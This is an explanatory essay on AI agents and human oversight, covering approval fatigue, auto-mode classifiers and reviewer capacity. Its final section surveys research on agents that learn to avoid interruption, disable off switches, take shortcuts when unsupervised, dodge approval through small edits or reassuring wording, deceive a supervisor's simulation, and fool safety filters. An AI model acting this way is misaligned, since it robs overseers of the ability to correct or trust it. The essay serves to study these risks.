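The experiments went well under favorable conditions. In the gridworld, the pretrained route ran through three patches of lava that had not existed during training. Questions and oversight each carried a penalty of 0.1, and the simulated human corrected the agent by picking a random action that avoided the lava. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, while both players went from intervening about half the time to 28% of the time. These penalties give attention less weight relative to errors than most workplaces do. A question plus a review carries a penalty of 0.2, compared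 with 50 for an accident, so for a single decision, review is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.4%.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has unclear instructions and real tools, such as a smart lock or a trading account. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, learned the two roles separately. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. This shows that two models can use a shared reward to learn when review is needed. But the overseer was also a model, and the penalty for asking did not depend on how long the overseer took to answer. The experiment therefore did not test how an agent behaves with a person who needs ten minutes to think.

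### A question that would change nothing

In the Oversight Game, both players know the state of the world. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, instead assumes that only the human knows what she values and only the agent knows how good its proposed action is. Tong also removes the physical state that carries over from one decision to the next, which allows exact results for a single round.

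In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way and that the load will fall, for an expected value of −840. Had the shelf been sound, the grab would have been worth +430. The operator on the floor can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. The robot foresees this. A question costs 100 and would change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the load comes down.

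The operator loses nothing by overseeing the robot in this example, and the two share the same reward. Cooperation fails because she learns nothing from a question. If both understood that the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard, she would take a question as a warning and stop the grab. Tong calculates that this understanding would improve the expected result by 96 units over never asking, even though the robot is only 50% sure that the operator has these preferences.

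Tong proved that the best joint rule for the robot's questions does not depend on the operator's prior belief about hazards, because a credible question replaces that belief. If she learns nothing about hazards from a question, the robot asks only when it is sufficiently sure of her preferences and she is already suspicious enough to intervene, which in this example means putting the chance of a hazard above 34%. A credible question would have prevented harm in the cases where the robot asks under the first rule but not the second. Over repeated rounds, she can learn from bad outcomes, or the robot can keep asking until she learns what its questions mean. Both take time, and she can learn from bad outcomes only after some loads have fallen.

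If an overseer usually approves requests, the agent estimates that her catch rate is low and stops asking her, even when it has seen a problem she would want to know about. The remedy is a request that states the problem. "The bracket is failing; please stop me unless you know otherwise" would help more than a bare question, provided she can trust it.

### Several agents and one person

An overseer with twenty open sessions has a different problem, which is that each agent treats its own wait as the one that matters. Hochstein quotes an engineer in Anthropic's study who compares the agents to children who sound as alarmed about needing a juice box opened as they do about a cut finger.

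*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how agents could share one person's attention. Each agent has a task with some missing information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can do either while a question to the person is pending. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. Every unfinished task adds a cost each period, and searching, submitting a question and receiving an answer each add a separate cost.

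Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two, and about 6% after three. Wang and colleagues proved that for a single agent with no other work left, whether to search again or ask depends on two thresholds in the number of failed searches.

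Their more surprising result is that an agent with more work of its own may do better to ask sooner. Suppose an answer takes five periods to arrive and the agent has four periods of other work. It finishes after five periods if it asks first and works while it waits, but after nine if it works first and then asks. Much of what the agent loses by waiting in the off-switch example comes from the assumption that it does nothing else in the meantime. The shop's agent could send its question about the column, tidy the rest of the database, and return to the column once the overseer has had the time she needs.

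Wang and colleagues proved that when there are several tasks, no rule that evaluates each task separately is optimal, because the urgency of one question depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays each other by sharing the human. It is optimal when no more than two tasks still lack information, and its cost is at most twice the optimum when only the human can supply the answers. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

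This model assumes that the agents cooperate. A central controller makes every decision for them and minimises their total cost. Agents with separate scores would ignore the delays their questions cause for others, so they might ask too much, unlike the agent in the off-switch example, which asked too little.

The model also leaves out deliberation, since the human always answers correctly and takes one period however hard the question. It also covers only requests for information. If an agent finds the delivery limit in an old order, it can withdraw its question and everybody gains. But an agent can't find permission by searching. If the shop's agent asks whether it may delete the column, then withdraws the request after reading in a log that no program uses the column, the human no longer reviews the deletion. Software that handles both kinds of request in one queue should allow agents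 to withdraw only requests for information.

### What developers tell their models about pausing

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, also addresses when the model should pause. It says that stopping for human input can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, and encourages Claude to reduce these delays, for instance by finding a way to put a question to a person, keeping its choices clear and reversible, and working on something else in the meantime. It also calls for special caution about destructive actions, and says that a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

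This fits the inequality quite well, because working in the meantime lowers c and a reversible choice lowers the harm that a review could prevent. If the shop's agent hides the column for three months before deleting it, a mistake might do 2 units of harm instead of 40. The expected preventable harm is then 0.2 units, and going ahead without an answer is reasonable. A destructive action could do a lot of harm, so it justifies a long wait.

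But under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. An agent that followed this would not skip a required review to save time, whatever the value of c. Overman and Bayati's theorem likewise first restricts the players to safe behaviour and only then minimises the cost of oversight. The constitution gives no figure for what a minute of waiting is worth, so Claude has to judge that for itself when no review is required.

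In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent. Within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value, and their instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI's reason for the change is that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. If the shop's overseer has written that the agent must check with her before deleting anything from the live database, that instruction settles whether to pause. Without it, the agent has to estimate what she would want, and an agent that has learned to treat the minutes she takes as a loss may estimate that she would rather not be asked.

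## How frequent approval requests shorten human review

An agent that asks for approval too often can end up as poorly supervised as one that never asks. If the online shop's agent requests permission for every log search and test run, its overseer may approve 150 harmless commands in one morning. When it then asks to delete the old discount codes, she may click "approve" from habit. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people who click through prompts and "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

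### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier built on a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including a controlled experiment.

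Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

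Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
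| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Those testers may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts at work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to protect a test environment. The late group may also contain more fast clickers, who are most likely to reach 50 prompts, unless the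 researchers chose the moment of the swap at random.

The published results include the number of approvals but not the review times. Late testers may have spent less time reading, or they may have read for just as long and noticed less.

### How the set-up favours the classifier

Testers had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command in a test environment, and might have been more careful with an employer's database. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful than usual.

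The altered text matters more because it made the case easy for the classifier. The swapped command was dangerous and had no connection with anything the tester had asked for, which is exactly what the classifier is meant to detect. According to Anthropic's earlier engineering post, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, and treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

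The engineering post also reports a harder test, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The version of the classifier at that time missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The shop's agent could easily cause the same mistake, because its overseer did ask it to tidy the database.

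Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points to the 11% of commands that the classifier missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that even considerable bias would not change which rate is higher, at least for commands this obviously dangerous.

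The comparison from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions.

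### What people approve in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read plans. But a developer can reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step.

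Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often run unchecked.

Developers also report cursory review. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

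Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code and reviewing actions seem to be separate habits, which is a problem when a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

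Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warnings alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, though it doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless.

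### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions from before the change of default. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The share of turns in which people interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next.

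The two trends are compatible if people keep watching the agent after they turn on automatic approval. People who are asked to approve each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic explains the trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes a similar range of oversight among developers, who set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it live and review the result afterwards. A developer can stop approving each step and still do all four.

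But the numbers don't require anyone to have become more watchful. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval, whatever their experience, and all sessions have the same number of turns. With 20% of sessions on automatic, the overall rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%.

With 40% on automatic, it is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

In that case, the change of mode would explain the whole rise. Anthropic acknowledges other possible causes, including harder tasks among experienced users and a default that started everyone on manual approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

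People interrupted Claude mostly to steer its work. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can redirect work in progress, but it comes too late to stop a deletion that takes half a second.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its reasons for stopping included offering a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), obtaining missing credentials or access (12%), and getting approval before acting (11%). These stops could make up for some of the lost approvals, because the agent stops when it is unsure.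 They can't help when it is confidently wrong, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic uses these results to argue against rules that would require a human to approve every action, saying that such rules add friction without necessarily adding safety. The study supports the claim about friction better than the claim about safety, because it measured how people supervise, not how many harmful actions each style of supervision catches.

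### A reviewer with limited attention

If every request uses up some attention, a system can become less safe by asking more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with 125 possible actions of a coding agent, many of them ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and every action that reached a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

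r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
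| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions can run without review if the system sends too few for approval, or reach a reviewer who has stopped reading if it sends too many. For example, if a day's only dangerous action comes 100th and the system sends everything, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests has a 20% chance of catching it. If a filter removes three quarters of the requests but lets the dangerous one through, it arrives around 25th and she is sure to catch it. In this model, the filter is therefore worth having if it has a more than 20% chance of letting the dangerous action through to her.

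An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success against a system that sends 88% of routine actions for review. Against a system that sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

Turan measured the risk scores but assumed reviewer fatigue, and no human reviewers took part. Turan states that the result that more review can reduce safety follows from the shape of the formula. The figure for disagreement between reviewers comes from a language model playing three characters. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

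Anthropic's experiment measured 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. This drop supports the downward slope, but Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. If people start at 17%, sending them fewer requests in one session can recover at most 12 percentage points. A larger gain would require making requests easier to judge, or sending so few over several months that people get used to reading them again.

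### The case for replacing the prompt

Supporters of automated checks can point out that few users review approval requests carefully. Most either approve nearly everything or have written rules to avoid the requests. A classifier doesn't tire, and it can reduce how often users are interrupted. In Cursor, another coding tool, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats that use it lead to an interruption.

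In October 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on three plans. By 12 November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The wider use of auto mode weakens an argument in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which took industry practice as evidence that humans were indispensable, since 15 of the 21 commercial systems it examined in April asked for approval while the agent worked.

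Anthropic does not present auto mode as a full replacement for human review. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its engineering post, it concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reads every request carefully.

### The case for repairing the prompt

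The opposing view is that people stopped reading approval prompts because the prompts contained little useful information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and a developer can't learn what that code will do by spending longer on the prompt.

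An overseer's approvals and refusals can also be poor evidence of what they want. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, watched the agent try another way, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. It was unclear whether a refusal applied to one command or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call for interfaces that support the overseer's attention, and add that approvals given without thought may become training data.

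*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best sign that people can do much better than 13.6%. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, data or amount. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and 22 of the 34 refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

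Plain language may have helped, but so may other differences. The session took about 11 minutes, so every participant saw fewer than fifty prompts. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which frequently reminded participants to stay alert. Buying unrequested travel insurance is also a different kind of mistake from running a dangerous command.

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in Yan's second group, where a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the first group. They averaged 12 seconds per prompt, against 8 seconds in the first group. This difference may not mean that frequent requests shorten review, because the first group's average includes the eight routine prompts. If those took just under three seconds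 each, both groups spent the same time on the other ten.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They wanted to keep most decisions for themselves and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions.

Better prompts may also fail when the problem is hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when nothing failed, they often missed the defect and felt highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed it, so even a long, active review may include little scrutiny of the part that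 matters.

### What only the overseer knows

Removing the approval prompt also removes a chance for the overseer to object. On Sheridan's scale, an action that the classifier allows moves from level 5 (approval first) to around level 7 (report afterwards). An overseer who habitually clicked "approve" within a second loses very little in practice, but one who used to stop at deletions loses the pause in which she might have remembered that finance needs the codes being deleted.

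That reason appears nowhere in the session, so no classifier could find it. Wang, Li and Tian argue more generally that some requests are ambiguous because information is missing, and that a more capable model can't supply information it was never given.

The choice between the two sides therefore depends on how many harmful requests only the overseer can recognise. Call that share d. Suppose the classifier catches 89% of the other harmful requests and none of these, while the overseer catches a share r of both kinds. The classifier alone stops more harm if

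0.89 × (1 − d) > r.

This holds when d is below about 85% for a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers (r = 0.136), but only when d is below about 33% for one as attentive as Yan's first group (r = 0.596). The two rates come from different people, prompts and dangers, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that the same classifier can be much better than one approval process and worse than another.

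The existing data are strong evidence against relying on frequent, technical prompts to stop obviously dangerous commands. They don't show whether clearer, rarer prompts would work better than the classifier, because no experiment compared the two on the same dangerous actions over long sessions. They also provide no estimate of d. Anthropic's testers had little chance to raise an objection like the one about finance, because none of them was working on their own project.

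## Whether training teaches agents to route around oversight

Approval prompts fail when people stop reading them. They could also fail if training rewards the agent for getting work past people quickly. Penalizing an agent for waiting gives it a reason to avoid review, but whether it learns to do so depends on the training method, what the agent happens to try, and what the training record contains.

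Routing around oversight covers at least three behaviours, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

| Behaviour | Example at the online shop | Evidence that training caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking less | The agent deletes a table without a question, where asking was up to the agent | Fewer questions after training at points where an answer would have changed the outcome |
| Easing approval | The agent describes the deletion of the discount codes as "routine cleanup" | After training, reviewers approve more bad requests, or approve them faster |
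| Acting despite a hold | The agent deletes the column while a required approval is still pending | More attempts to act during required holds after training |

Asking overseers less often can be an improvement, since an agent that has learned which database tables hold only test data has no reason to ask about them. Requests worded in a way that speeds up approval may simply be clearer. But an agent that acts when it is required to wait commits a breach, even if the action turns out to be harmless.

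### How an interruption becomes something to avoid

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a high return, meaning the total reward it receives over time. If people tend to interrupt the agent after a certain action, and the interruption lowers its return, training makes that action less likely, even if the agent has no concept of an overseer.

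*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Outdoor trips therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed the task it was learning.

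A slow approval can have the same effect. Suppose the shop's agent earns 10 points for getting rid of the column and loses 0.1 points a minute. Deleting the column takes two minutes of work and an hour of waiting for approval, which leaves 3.8 points. Emptying it through small edits that need no approval takes eight minutes and leaves 9.2 points. If the overseer answered in six minutes, both methods would score 9.2.

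The agent can learn to prefer the small edits only if it tries them during training. Even if it does so by accident in only one attempt in a hundred, those attempts score far above its average, so training makes them more common. A penalty for forbidden edits would counter this. But if a monitor catches only one job in five, and the agent keeps its 10 points even when caught, the penalty has to exceed 27 points before waiting for approval scores better.

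### The definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted people to be able to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone interrupts it, the agent follows a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as stopping or backing away from a cliff, and later returns to its own.

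A policy is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it tends towards the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. To make this exact, let θ be the probability that a press of the button takes effect. For any rule about when to interrupt and any forced behaviour, there must be some way of raising θ towards 1 over time so that

(value of the best policy) − (value of the learned policy) → 0.

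Both values are calculated from the situations the interrupted agent reaches, assuming no further interruptions. In a weaker version of the definition, the difference only has to shrink to zero on average over time. θ has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop at the same point would never learn what happens after it.

Two classic algorithms show what the definition requires. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the estimated return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward r just received plus a discounted value for the next state s′, but they calculate that value differently:

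- Q-learning uses r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), which assumes the best available next action;
- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

On a single outdoor trip, the warehouse robot earns 0 for going outside, then 1 for carrying the box or 0 if it is forced to shut down. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 however often it rains, because it calculates as if the robot will carry the box. Sarsa averages over what happened and values going outside at 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so a robot trained with Q-learning goes outside, while one trained with Sarsa stays in to sort.

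Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. In the variant they call Safe Sarsa, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be made safely interruptible as easily.

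The guarantee suits a stop button better than an approval request, because the agent has to send the request itself and has no reason to if it is indifferent to interruptions. Such an agent also acts as if no interruption will come, so it would not learn to ask early and do other work while a slow overseer thinks. Orseau and Armstrong saw a related problem with scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown at two every morning. The agent should prepare for those, and they thought this might need a completely different solution. They also assumed that the designer had chosen the correct reward, which is not true of an objective that penalizes waiting too heavily.

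### An off switch and an absent supervisor

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two neural-network agents, Rainbow and A2C, on small grids. Rainbow descends from Q-learning. A2C is an on-policy method, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does.

In the off-switch test, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step. The direct route crossed a cell where it had a 50% chance of getting stuck until the episode ended, after up to 100 steps, still losing a point each step. A button disabled this interruption, but reaching it meant a longer route. If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, for example, the expected return is

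0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29

on the direct route and 38 with the button.

A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruption, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow's result depended on a change Leike and colleagues had to make to their code, so that its training record contained the action the interruption forced rather than the one the agent had proposed. Otherwise the record would have shown the agent trying to move on and getting stuck, which a Q-learner can also learn to avoid. The way an engineer logs an interruption can therefore affect whether an agent learns to avoid it.

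The absent-supervisor test offered a shortcut that carried a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was present in half of the episodes, and the agent could see whether this was the case. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow's indifference to interruptions did not prevent this, because nobody was overriding its actions and the supervisor's absence changed the reward itself.

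If the agents had not been able to see the supervisor, the expected penalty would have been 15 points every time, and the longer route would have been better if it added fewer than 15 steps. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. Systems that infer hesitation conflict with this suggestion, because an agent that can tell from scrolling whether its overseer is reading has much of the information that random inspections are meant to withhold.

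### When somebody overrides the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem. In their model, the agent's policy proposes an action at each step, and a second rule determines which action happens. That rule could represent a human veto, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They distinguish two ways an agent could learn to respond to the rule.

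The agent may steer towards situations in which overrides are weaker, for instance by hiding from its overseer or disabling a switch. The shop's agent would do this if it learned to start deletions during the overseer's lunch break. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent may also choose actions that don't trigger an override, such as small edits that need no approval, or make itself look acceptable to whoever is checking, for instance by describing a deletion in reassuring terms. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive for this an adversarial policy incentive.

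The incentives depend on what the training method optimises. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward create both incentives, while Q-learning creates neither. Two adaptations of Sarsa differ in the action they use for updates. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action from the agent's own policy and creates neither incentive. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was carried out and creates only the state incentive, because it accounts for future overrides but not for one in the current step.

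Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either, it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real attempt, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent received −3. In 10% of episodes, the agent ended up in the place it had not chosen. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules, and the last row shows a properly behaved agent for comparison.

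| Training method | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (Proper behaviour) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies, which search over whole policies, produced an agent that behaved well in the supervisor's simulation and exploited a flaw in its reward afterwards. The agent learned this deceptive policy because it earned the highest reward. The Q-learning agent kept getting caught, which Langlois and Everitt consider arguably preferable because it lets the overseer see that the reward is flawed. All 100 training runs gave the same policies.

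Their results also corrected Leike's team, which had attributed the difference between its agents to on-policy versus off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another of the gridworlds, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. No method avoided the whisky without also disabling the off switch. A learner treats a human veto and damage to itself the same way unless the designer records them differently.

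Langlois and Everitt also mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent trained behind a learned safety filter found inputs that fooled the filter. Like the agent trained with evolution strategies, this agent got past a check by learning what the check could not detect.

### From gridworlds to language models

The gridworld agents had only a few actions and no language. Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of whole sequences of actions that scored well. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that need modification to be safely interruptible. So Q-learning's guarantee doesn't cover AI agents built on language models, though the lack of a proof doesn't mean they will learn to avoid review.

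In the model of overridden actions, as restated in *Discovering Agents* (2022), the agent observes the state but not the modification. A language-model agent, however, can usually read a refusal in its own transcript and try something else. It can therefore work around an overseer within one session without any training on that overseer's behaviour, and a log of the session alone doesn't show whether it learned to do this in training.

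More recently, *SpeakRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on conversations with vague requests, with a second language model scoring the quality of their questions. The trained models asked for missing details when a request was unclear, completed more tasks and had shorter conversations. An early question can evidently save time, so pressure to finish quickly need not make models ask less.

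*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained models on questions about tables, passages and general knowledge, scoring them equally on their final answers and on the useful information their clarifying questions brought in. The paper also describes work by Berant and colleagues in which a cost coefficient steers a model trained through self-play, so a developer can adjust the model's behaviour by changing that coefficient. The agent in the Oversight Game also learned to ask mainly at the risky points.

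These results are encouraging for agents that ask too little, but most concern clarification. A clarifying question helps the agent finish the task by establishing, for example, which table the user meant. A request for permission can stop the task altogether, so rewarding completion discourages the agent from making one. A model could therefore learn to ask which table to delete while also learning not to seek permission for the deletion.

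### When tired approvals become rewards

Mitchell and colleagues propose a way training could teach an agent to make approval easier to get, even if no developer intended it. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads fluently. If the developer then treats approvals as evidence of success, training favours the outputs that tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs make the next overseer less likely to think hard, and that overseer's approvals are used in the next round of training.

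Mitchell and colleagues did not test this argument with a training experiment. It depends on the developer using approvals as a reward. If approvals only unblock actions and the reward comes from checks on the finished work, tired reviewers can still approve mistakes, but their approvals won't teach the agent to seek out tired reviewers.

Approval rates from Claude Code give a rough idea of how weak a training signal approval could be. Users approved about 97% of ordinary permission prompts, and paid testers approved about 86% of plainly dangerous commands, though the two rates come from different people and settings. An agent rewarded only for approval would gain about 11 percentage points by replacing a dangerous command with an ordinary one. It would gain just as much by keeping the dangerous command and wording the request so that approval rose by the same amount. A bonus for fast approval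 would further reward reassuring wording if that wording also shortened the review.

Some evidence supports the first part of the loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. A study of real Claude conversations found that users rated exchanges favourably even though their beliefs, values or actions had become less aligned with reality. People can therefore give high ratings to behaviour that weakens their judgement. Neither finding shows that an agent trained on approvals of its actions learns to write requests that people skim.

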